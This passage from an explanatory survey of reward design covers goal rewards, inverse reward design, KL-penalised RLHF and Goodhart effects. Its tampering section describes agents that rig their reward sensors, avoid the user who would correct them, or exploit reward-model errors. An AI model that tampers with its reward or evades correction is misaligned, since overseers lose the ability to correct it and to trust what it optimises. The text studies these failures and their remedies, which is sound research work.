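where s and a are the last state and action before that time. The reward is the log of the probability that the next state will be g.

The goal's log density is an informative reward even far from the goal if the agent's model predicts a spread of next positions. For example, suppose the model uses a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, with a scale of 1 metre. The log density is −5.69 when the goal is 5 metres from the predicted position and −4.69 when it is 4 metres away, so the reward rises by 1 for each metre of progress.

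Averaging logarithms also makes the agent more cautious than maximising the probability of success would. Suppose one action leads to a state from which the agent reaches g with probability 0.5, while another is equally likely to lead to a state where that probability is 0.9 or one where it is 0.2. The second action has the higher average probability, 0.55, but the agent prefers the first because its average logarithm is −0.69, compared with −0.86 for the second.

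Usually the time of arrival doesn't matter. With a fixed discount factor, the update becomes

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) log p(g | s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where V(s) is the average Q(s, a) minus the KL divergence of the policy from the prior. Rudner and colleagues replace γ with a learned probability that the agent has not yet arrived, and charge a further KL penalty if it departs from a prior over arrival times. When g is likely at the next step compared with the value of continuing, this probability falls and the immediate signal counts for more. It also fell in states from which the agent could no longer reach the goal.

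The Outcome-Driven Actor–Critic (ODAC) algorithm was the only method tested that performed consistently well on six simulated tasks: moving around a box, walking, pushing objects with two different arms, turning a tap and opening a window. It was compared with methods including hindsight experience replay, which learns by treating states the agent happened to reach as if they had been its goals, and with hand-designed rewards. The only hand-designed reward that led to faster learning than ODAC was the one for moving around the box, and the difference was slight.

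A further test suggests that the improvement came more from letting the discount factor vary than from the learned model. When Rudner and colleagues replaced the learned model with a crude one that always predicts no movement, with a fixed spread, performance hardly changed. With that model and a Laplace distribution, the reward is the negative distance to the goal, summed over the coordinates. Holding the discount factor constant hurt performance more, raising the average final distance from 13 to 37 per cent of the starting distance on the tap task and from 19 to 53 per cent on one of the pushing tasks.

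The designer therefore specifies a distance function only implicitly, by choosing the coordinates, their scale and the model's family of distributions. She also decides what g leaves out. In one pushing task, g contained only the object's position, so any final position of the arm was equally acceptable.

### Asking for a high return

A designer with a large record of past behaviour can train a model to predict the next action from the current state and the return that eventually followed. To get good behaviour, she gives the model a high return as input and uses the action it predicts. Decision Transformers, introduced in 2021, work this way, and a similar model can take a goal instead of a return.

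When outcomes are uncertain, this repeats the stairwell mistake, since many of the recorded attempts with high returns were lucky. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) analyses a separate fault, called incoherence, that appears even when every action has a known result. The paper illustrates it with a mountain race.

At the start, a runner can go up to a ridge or down into a forest. On the ridge, one turn leads quickly to the finish and always succeeds, and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both turns lead to the finish more slowly and succeed with probability 3/4. If the runners in the record chose at random, half of those on the ridge and three quarters of those in the forest succeeded. Conditioning on success therefore sends the agent to the ridge with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4.

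Yet the same conditioned policy never takes the wrong turn on the ridge, so it would always succeed there. It takes the ridge only 40 per cent of the time because it makes its first choice as if its later choices will be random. Its overall success rate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.85. A more accurate model of the record would not help, because 40 per cent of the successful random runners did take the ridge.

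The solution is to retrain the model on the agent's own attempts and condition on success again. The ridge now has a success rate of 1, and the probability of choosing it rises to 0.47, then to 0.54 and 0.61 over the next two rounds. Karwowski and Douglas prove that the process ends at an optimal policy if the original record gives every action some probability. When actions have fixed results, each round has the same effect as lowering the temperature in Rawlik and colleagues' method. Karwowski and Douglas rely on proofs and toy problems, so how much incoherence harms large trained models remains untested.

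### Correct answers as events

When a language model is trained on mathematics or programming, success is naturally an event, because a checker either accepts or rejects each answer. If p is the probability that one attempt at a problem is correct, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p over the problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the average of log p, the log likelihood of being correct.

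Raising a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.01 to the expected reward, the same as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. But the first change adds 0.69 to the log likelihood and the second only 0.02, so the log-likelihood objective puts far more weight on hard problems.

Estimating log p directly is difficult when correct answers are rare, but it can be written as a series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

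Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the series, while the proposed method, MaxRL, keeps more. For each problem the model makes N attempts, and training raises the probability of the correct ones. The basic rule for maximising expected reward divides the total update by N, while MaxRL divides it by the number of correct attempts. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, each receives a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/16. On average, the MaxRL update equals the gradient of the first N terms, so extra attempts bring the objective closer to log p as well as reducing noise.

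The table shows how much weight each method gives to a small improvement in the pass rate. GRPO, a widely used method for training reasoning models, divides by the spread of the rewards.

| Pass rate | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL with 16 terms | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO also emphasises hard problems, but it gives equal emphasis to problems that the model has almost mastered.

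On a set of a million mazes, a small model trained by MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than one trained on expected reward with 128. With 16 attempts, it also beat GRPO with 128. With language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. When a perfect checker could pick out any correct answer, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than the GRPO models. These models are small by current standards. MaxRL works only with yes-or-no rewards and learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Because it emphasizes rare successes, it also magnifies the effect of a wrong answer that a faulty checker accepts.

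### Learning from the best attempts

MaxRL and GRPO need several attempts from the same starting point, which may be impossible when an agent works on a live computer system. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) uses stored attempts instead. It repeatedly draws C of them at random, keeps the K with the highest returns, and trains the model to make those more probable. This adapts the cross-entropy method, an optimisation technique from the 1990s. Because the training conditions on which attempts won a comparison, only the ranking of their returns matters.

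This limits the influence of any one attempt. With C = 4 and K = 1, the best attempt in a large store is selected four times as often as under random sampling, however high its return, and the median attempt is selected half as often as under random sampling. With exponential weights, by contrast, an attempt whose return was 10 higher than another's would count about 22,000 times as much.

The objective differs from expected reward when returns are noisy. Ranking pulls the apparent value of a noisy option towards a threshold set by K and C, so a poor option with variable results looks better than it is. In a test, one option returned 10 on average, and another returned 0 on average but varied much more. As the variation increased, the ranking method eventually chose between them at random. GRPO kept choosing the better option, but only if its updates became smaller as the noise grew. When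 the returns included rare, very large values, GRPO failed and the ranking method remained stable.

With language models, the method matched GRPO and PPO, another standard algorithm, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban when it kept the best one or two of five attempts. When it kept three, the success rate rose to about 0.4 and then collapsed. If fewer than three attempts succeed, the method also keeps failures, which the model learns to imitate, making successes rarer still. On a question-answering test with a search tool, keeping the best of four attempts gave 35.5 per cent correct answers, compared with published results of 33.6 for GRPO and 32.5 for PPO. de Vries and colleagues consider this difference to be within the noise, and the method less suitable where luck has a large and permanent effect on returns.

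## Treating the written reward as evidence about the intended one

In the methods described so far, the agent treats what the designer supplies (a reward, a preference distribution or a set of examples) as the definition of its task. It can instead treat this input as evidence about an intended reward that she hasn't written down. The agent then gives each candidate reward a probability, updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, and acts without knowing for certain which candidate is right.

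### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward that would explain them. This requires a likelihood, the probability of a demonstration given a reward. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the likelihood applies to a whole trajectory:

p(τ | w) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w)

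Here φ(τ) counts the features of the trajectory, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and w gives the reward for each feature, so w·φ(τ) is the return. Z(w) is the total over all trajectories. This is the van's distribution over routes, used here to infer returns from routes.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, models each action separately:

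p(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), summing over the actions b

Q(s, a) is the ordinary (not soft) value of action a in state s under the candidate reward R. The number β measures how reliable the demonstrator is. She acts at random when β is 0 and almost always takes the best action when β is high. The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of the action probabilities over its steps.

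Suppose a driver takes the direct road on three trips. If the three possible routes have returns of −1, −2 and −4, he has a 0.71 probability of taking the direct road on each trip. If he doesn't care which route he takes, that probability is one third. Starting from equal priors, the three trips raise the probability of the first explanation to 0.90.

But no number of trips could distinguish returns of −1, −2 and −4 from returns of 9, 8 and 6, because adding the same amount to every route's return doesn't change the likelihood of the driver's choices. If β is unknown, doubling the returns and halving β also leaves the likelihood unchanged. So does adding 1 to the reward for reaching the second junction and subtracting 1 from the reward for leaving it. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) compares learned rewards with true ones using the EPIC distance, which ignores all three kinds of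 difference. These ambiguities are mostly harmless, because rewards that differ only in these ways have the same best policy when all trajectories are equally long.

Demonstrations leave a more serious ambiguity about things they never involved. If none of the three roads passes a school, any penalty for passing one fits the trips equally well. The general problem, that behaviour can't single out one reward, is called unidentifiability. It also affects learning constraints from demonstrations.

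### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) applies the same reasoning to a reward that someone has written down. It assumes that a designer tends to choose a proxy reward that produces good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. The proxy is then good evidence about what she wants there, but little evidence about what she wants when the robot encounters something that environment lacks. In the paper's main example, a robot has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. The designer never considers lava, which the robot later encounters.

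The probability that she writes a proxy with weights w̃, if her intended weights are w* and the training environment is M̃, is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average feature count of a robot that follows the proxy in the training environment. The product w*·φ̃ is therefore the intended return that the proxy would bring about, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule gives

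P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z̃(w*)

Z̃(w*) is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. Without dividing by it, the robot would favour any candidate that gave every trajectory a high return. Adding 100 to every trajectory's return multiplies both the exponential and Z̃ by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and the candidate gains no advantage.

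Calculating Z̃ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. They can sample a limited number of proxies, or sum over trajectories instead of proxies, which turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The robot then works out how it would behave under the proxy in the training environment, treats that behavior as β demonstrations by an expert, and infers a reward from them.

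Now suppose that lava never appeared in training. Its count is zero in every training trajectory, so its weight drops out of both the exponential and Z̃, and the posterior for that weight equals the prior. Let the prior give equal probability to −4, 0 and +1. After training, the robot finds a shortcut that saves 2 but crosses one lava cell.

| Lava's weight | Value of the shortcut compared with the long way |
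|---|---|
| −4 | −2 |
| 0 | 2 |
| +1 | 3 |
| Average | 1 |

A robot that follows the proxy literally gives lava a weight of 0 and takes the shortcut. A robot that maximises the average return over the posterior also takes it, because averaging over rewards is the same as using one average reward, so the uncertainty has no effect on its choice. Only a robot that judges each route by its worst case, here −2, avoids the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a planner of this kind, which samples weights from the posterior and looks for the trajectory with the best worst-case return.

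"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious robot, which treated the written reward as evidence about the intended one, on grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while 5 per cent of each test map was lava. In one version, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, and it avoided the lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. There, the robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed. Overall, it entered lava substantially less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally.

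A harder version had no feature for lava. Each cell instead produced 50 numbers that depended on its terrain, and the proxy came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because rewards that penalised lava fitted the training map as well as the proxy did. All the methods did worse when the proxy used a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

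Unlike planning by averages, worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the designer sets the zero of the scale at one of two actions, that action scores 0 under every candidate reward, and the other is chosen only if it scores above 0 under all of them. Moving the zero to the other action gives that action the advantage instead. In an initial comparison, setting the zero at the average feature counts from training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

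The cautious planner avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If lava's weight could be −4, 0 or +100, the shortcut would be worth 34 on average, but the robot would still not take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the solution to depend mainly on asking the designer further questions.

A designer may know the intended reward only implicitly, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes, but she can still write a reward for another environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards as observations of one intended reward. It found that this reduced the burden on designers and improved performance.

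Suppose the second map contains the shortcut, and the designer chooses between a proxy that sends the robot across the lava and one that sends it the long way. With β = 1, she chooses the long way with probability 1/(1 + exp(2 + w)), where w is lava's weight. This probability is 0.88 for a weight of −4, 0.12 for 0 and 0.05 for +1. If she chooses the long way, the posterior probabilities of these weights become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.05. The shortcut is then worth −1.3 on average, so even a robot that maximises the average avoids it.

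### Reward signals and tampering

The agent can also treat the rewards it receives during operation as evidence, which matters if it can interfere with their source. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, such as the program that computes it or the information that program receives. The paper distinguishes this from gaming an intact reward function, which is what the CoastRunners agent did.

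Learning what the reward stands for doesn't by itself remove the incentive to tamper. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a chess-playing agent that can reach either a neutral position or a lost one. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values a loss at −1 and probability 1/3 to one that values it at +1. Both value the neutral position at 0. The agent can also set its reward sensor to always read +1.

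If the agent loses and rigs the sensor to show a reward of +1, that reward will be consistent only with the second utility function, so the agent will become certain that losing is good. An agent that values actions by what it will believe afterwards therefore gives this plan a value of 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

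Their solution compares two predictions of the reward, one from the agent's model of the world, including its sensors, and the other from its beliefs about the utility function. In a lost position with the sensor rigged to report +1, the first prediction gives a reward of +1 a probability of 1, and the second gives it a probability of 1/3. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions agree, so it can't carry out this plan. Losing with a working sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it sees, but it can't gain by steering its beliefs towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

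In a toy model with 20 states, an ordinary agent always tampered with its sensor, while the constraint limited the other agent to actions that kept the sensor working under most settings. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The designer also has to supply a prior over utility functions that matches the agent's predictions, and one way to construct this prior requires some states where the sensor is known to work.

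Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in a grid where the agent should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. The reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake. Visiting the user corrects this, but the agent can also step on tiles that change the rewards.

| Design | Best behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximise whatever reward arrives | Change the program to reward both, then collect rocks and diamonds |
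| Judge plans by the current program, anticipating how changes to it would affect later actions | Avoid the user and the tiles, and collect rocks |
| Judge plans by the current program, ignoring future changes to it | Leave the tiles alone, accept the correction and collect diamonds |
| Infer the intended reward from the user's correction | Visit the user as soon as possible, then collect diamonds |

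The last design works only if the agent knows that the correction is trustworthy. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's messages relate to that reward. The designer has to specify how likely each message is given each possible intended reward, and if she gets this wrong, the agent may ignore a genuine correction. The agent also has an incentive to get more information, possibly by interrogating the user.

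*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea of judging changes by current values to ordinary deep reinforcement learning. The agent learns a model of the reward from data that contains no hacking. When a new experience brings a reward that differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the program trains two copies of the agent for a while, one with the experience and one without. It scores both copies with the agent's current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower.

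If those scores are always within ε of the intended return, the program rejects any experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The proof doesn't show how to make ε small.

In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the standard algorithms learned to exploit the proxy. In one grid, a spurious reward of 5 for pressing a cell led the standard agent to push a box the wrong way. A robot arm could earn a one-time reward of 50 from a hidden button. Comparing the agent before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking, because one step barely changes the policy.

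Much of the benefit came from the clean data. An agent that kept its initial reward model, without checking new experiences, matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues removed the exploit before collecting this data, so they had to know what it was. For the robot tasks, they could use data from random behaviour, which rarely triggered the exploit. They acknowledge that the method would not stop the CoastRunners agent if the reward model had already learned to value the targets.

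### Combining feedback and choosing questions

People can also give feedback by comparing two trajectories, rating one, or stopping the agent. In the Bayesian approach, each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, and the posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of these likelihoods. Baur and colleagues use the following:

- For a comparison, a person prefers trajectory A to B with probability exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))], where R is the return. Reward models for language models commonly use this formula too.
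- For a rating, the return plus some random error falls between two thresholds, which need not be evenly spaced.
- For a stop, the probability rises with the return the agent has recently given up by taking worse actions than it could have.
- For a demonstration, they use the Bayesian likelihood given earlier.

Their method, MAVRL, trains one neural network to estimate the reward and its uncertainty from all four kinds of feedback. The designer no longer has to decide how much weight each kind gets, but still has to specify how noisy each one is. Using all four gave the best or nearly the best policy in four of six simulated environments. On a moon-landing task, demonstrations alone produced a better policy, which even outperformed the one trained on the true reward. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback fixed in the grid worlds, a single informative kind often beat a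 mixture, so part of the advantage of combining them there came from having more data.

The agent can also choose what to ask. A common rule is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy it would have if the agent knew the reward. Suppose the robot considers three lava weights equally likely and asks the designer to compare the shortcut with the long way. With β = 1, she prefers the shortcut with probability 0.12, 0.88 or 0.95, depending on the weight. The expected gain is 0.49 bits, out of a maximum of 1 for a two-way choice. Asking her to compare two dirt routes would give no information about the lava weight.

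This calculation requires a sample of plausible rewards, which takes a lot of computation to produce when the reward is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces the computation by tracking uncertainty in only 200 dimensions of the network's parameters and updating it after each answer. With 60 questions on each of 12 control tasks, the method predicted preferences as well as or better than four alternatives overall, and ran about five times as fast as training several networks. A simulated person answered the questions in those tests. When the labels came from a crowd of real people, none of the methods fitted them well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences in people's preferences.

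### When the assumptions are wrong

Bayesian inference can't find a reward that the prior gives zero probability. If lava's true weight is −40, but the robot considers only −4, 0 and +1, a shortcut through lava that saves 5 looks worth at least 1 under every candidate. Even the cautious planner takes it and loses 35 under the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of a similar problem with the form of the reward. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, and if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no set of weights would represent the intended reward well.

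The likelihood can also be wrong. Baur and colleagues tested this by making the simulated feedback noisier than the model assumed, or by miscalibrating it in other ways. An agent with all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90 per cent of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were altered in this way, but only 38 to 50 per cent when the demonstrations were, although agents in these grids received just one demonstration each. Agents with a single kind of feedback sometimes kept as little as 10 per cent. These errors were all random or simple miscalibrations, and real people may also make systematic ones.

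One systematic error is to confuse means with ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. The states are a waiting state with a reward of 0, a halfway state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. From the waiting state, each attempt to reach the halfway state succeeds with a small probability. From the halfway state, the agent can stay or move to the goal, after which it returns to the waiting state.

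Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Always moving on earns an average of 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. Now suppose the proxy gives the halfway state a reward of 5 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. Under the proxy, always moving on earns 1.03 per step and staying halfway earns 5, so the agent stays there forever. Its intended reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between a state's reward and its value (the reward it is expected to lead to) has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

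Standard methods of learning from comparisons can confuse reward with value. A person who compares two short clips may prefer the one that ends closer to the goal, but the usual likelihood assumes that she considers only the rewards within each clip. If the clips show single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value of each state, plus a constant. This has been proved assuming unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. In a 2018 experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder that leads to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

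A designer who writes rewards by hand can avoid the problem by rewarding progress and penalizing its loss by the same amount, like the reward and penalty at the van's second junction. An agent that stays halfway then earns nothing extra. For learned rewards, *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a likelihood that adds the value of a clip's final state to the rewards within it, so that a program can estimate reward and value separately. Marklund and colleagues caution that separating them perfectly may be too difficult. In the three-state example, the halfway state's reward should be −1, and the agent gets stuck if the learned reward exceeds 0.99, an error of about 2 when the goal is worth 100.

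## Using a trusted policy as the prior

A reward function will probably be wrong somewhere, whether a person writes it or a program infers it. A designer who already has a policy that behaves acceptably can limit the damage by penalising the agent for departing from that policy. The trusted policy then acts as a prior.

The best-known use of this method is training language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so it is a policy whose actions are tokens and whose trajectories are whole replies. Developers first train a base model to predict a large body of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train a reward model on people's comparisons of replies and adjust the language model to score well on it. The unadjusted base model is the reference policy.

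### Why reward alone collapses the distribution

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that expected reward is the wrong objective for a language model. If one reply has the highest reward, the best policy always gives that reply, because any probability on another reply lowers the expected reward. Better exploration would only find that reply sooner. A perfect reward function would not help either, because Korbak et al. would not want a model that could produce only one text, even if that text were the best.

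They concede that in translation or summarisation a user may want only the single best output, but argue that the full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is. Researchers have observed the collapse in translation, story writing, dialogue and code generation, where the text became less fluent and more repetitive. In one experiment, a model earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and nothing extra for repeating it, yet it learned to mention Paris as often as possible.

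### Deriving the posterior

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the base model π₀. For a policy π that produces replies x, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where E is the average over the policy's replies and β sets the size of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and taking −β outside the average gives

J(π) = −β E[log π(x) − log π₀(x) − r(x)/β]

The last two terms are minus the logarithm of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β). Dividing that product by its total over all replies, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

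π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Since Z does not depend on the policy, the best policy is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectories.

This is Bayes' rule with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood, where β is the temperature. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the optimism that sent the delivery robot down the stairs doesn't arise. It can arise if the model queries a search engine or talks to a person, because the results of those actions are uncertain.

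In one of Korbak and colleagues' examples, r(x) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the likelihood is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the base model's texts, given that they are inoffensive. A program could sample from π* without training by generating texts from the base model and discarding each one with the probability that it is offensive. Setting β to 0.5 squares the likelihood, as if two independent judges had both passed the text.

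Korbak and his co-authors see the main benefit as separating two decisions. A designer first chooses the target distribution, then a way to approximate it, such as training the model or discarding some of its samples. If the model misbehaves, either the target was wrong or the approximation was poor, and the two problems need different fixes. The target need not come from an exponentiated reward. To stop a dialogue system from cursing, for example, a designer can multiply the prior by 0 for texts that contain a curse and by 1 for all others.

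"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that the penalty contributes more to the results than reward maximisation does, because training without it degrades the text. Generative distributional control, which minimises a KL divergence from a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results.

### Is the penalty only a practical device?

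Korbak and his co-authors also posted their argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, as *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*. One commenter objected that the best action is not random, so training should often end with a policy that has no randomness. The commenter argued that a designer who wants ten varied samples should reward variety, because closeness to web text is a strange way to ask for it. On this view, the penalty is useful because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing too fast for the reward model. Another commenter noted that the PPO algorithm already limits each change to the policy and, with suitable settings, can work without the penalty.

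The authors replied that web text may already reflect much of what people value. If so, the reward has to correct the prior only slightly and be accurate only for text similar to the prior's. They agreed that much depends on what the designer wants. Closeness to human text may be valuable in itself for a system that predicts or answers from human knowledge, but only a means to an end for a system that makes decisions.

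The derivation proves that the penalised objective and the posterior are equivalent, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because the posterior is the right target only if exp(r/β) is a sensible likelihood. A reward model trained on comparisons rarely gives the probability of any event that an observer could count, and developers choose β by trial and error. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the Bayesian reading but adds that explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the base model.

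### An error worth exploiting

Suppose a base model has three possible replies to a question: an ordinary one, a better one, and one that exploits an error in the reward model. The table gives their probabilities under π* at three values of β.

| Reply | Prior | Reward | β = 1 | β = 2.2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Better | 0.099 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
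| Exploit | 0.001 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.007 |

At β = 1, the exploit's weight is 0.001 × exp(10), or 22, far more than the ordinary reply's 0.9. At β = 5, its weight is only 0.007, but the stronger penalty also removes most of the benefit of training. The better reply's probability rises only from 0.099 to 0.12, and no value of β raises it above 0.14. If the reward model gave the exploit its proper reward of 0, the designer could set β to 0.2 and get the better reply 94 per cent of the time.

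The model exploits an error whenever the extra reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of how many times rarer the exploit is than the alternatives under the prior. The prior's protection therefore grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity. At β = 1, making the exploit ten times rarer cancels just 2.3 units of its reward. In this example, the exploit overtakes the ordinary reply once β falls below 1.47.

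### Loss of diversity

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the base model's diversity. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings even the theoretically optimal policy is not diverse. The formula for π* implies that the ratio of two replies' probabilities is their ratio under the prior times exp(difference in reward / β). If two replies are equally probable under the prior and β = 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the higher-reward reply more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

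Changing β does not affect the relative probabilities of replies with equal rewards, as in mathematics training where every correct answer earns 1. If two correct solutions have prior probabilities of 0.099 and 0.001, their ratio under the optimal policy is 99 to 1 at every β. More exploration cannot change this ratio, because it is part of the optimum.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. That order mattered in Levine's example, where the policy could have only one peak and had to choose between two good actions. But GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a language model can represent many peaks, so minimising the divergence in either order can reproduce a varied target. They conclude that the target itself usually lacks variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*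 (2026) also attributes the loss to the objective. It describes the KL penalty as counteracting the effect of maximising expected reward but needing careful tuning, and proposes instead dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own solution adjusts the rewards of replies that score above a chosen threshold. The most probable of these under the prior keeps its reward, and each of the others gets that same reward plus β times the log of how many times less probable it is. All the replies above the threshold then have equal probability under π*. The method improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

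In the three-reply example, however, this method would raise or lower the exploit's probability depending on β. With a threshold of 1, the exploit becomes exactly as probable as the better reply. At β = 1, this lowers the exploit's probability from 0.95 to 0.19, because its reward of 10 no longer counts. At β = 5, it raises the probability from 0.007 to 0.11, because the exploit's rarity no longer counts either.

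Less variety is a disadvantage when a user can try several answers and keep the best. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds, falls as training continues. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity declines continuously without the penalty. With the penalty, a model keeps some of the base model's variety but is less accurate in training. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the base model is already capable, but a weak base model can limit what the training achieves.

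Some of the lost variety is just wrong answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) therefore penalises only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, so the model can stop producing incorrect ones without penalty. This gave better results than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength on several sets of mathematics problems.

### Errors with heavy tails

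The exploit in the example had a fixed reward of 10. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what happens when the errors have no upper limit. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the base model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, as 1/t³ does, and light-tailed otherwise.

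If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. The proof constructs such a policy by making rewards above a threshold t slightly more common. Raising their probability to 10/t adds about 10 or more to the average reward. The table shows the KL divergence this requires, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

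| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if the old probability was 1/t³ | KL if the old probability was exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The penalty almost disappears as the threshold rises with the heavy tail, but not with the light tail. If the heavy tail comes from the error, a policy with almost no penalty can have an enormous proxy reward and a true utility no better than the base model's. Kwa and his co-authors call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Korbak and colleagues' posterior does not exist in this case, because the average of exp(r/β) under the base model is infinite at every β.

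The theorems are more encouraging when the reward is light-tailed. A limit on KL divergence then also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL limit does. If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true utility grow without bound.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They show how much depends on it with an example in which the error averages zero at every level of utility. Utility has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on replies whose utility lies between −1 and 1, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the very highest scores then come from errors on these mediocre replies, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise the average utility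 above about 1.

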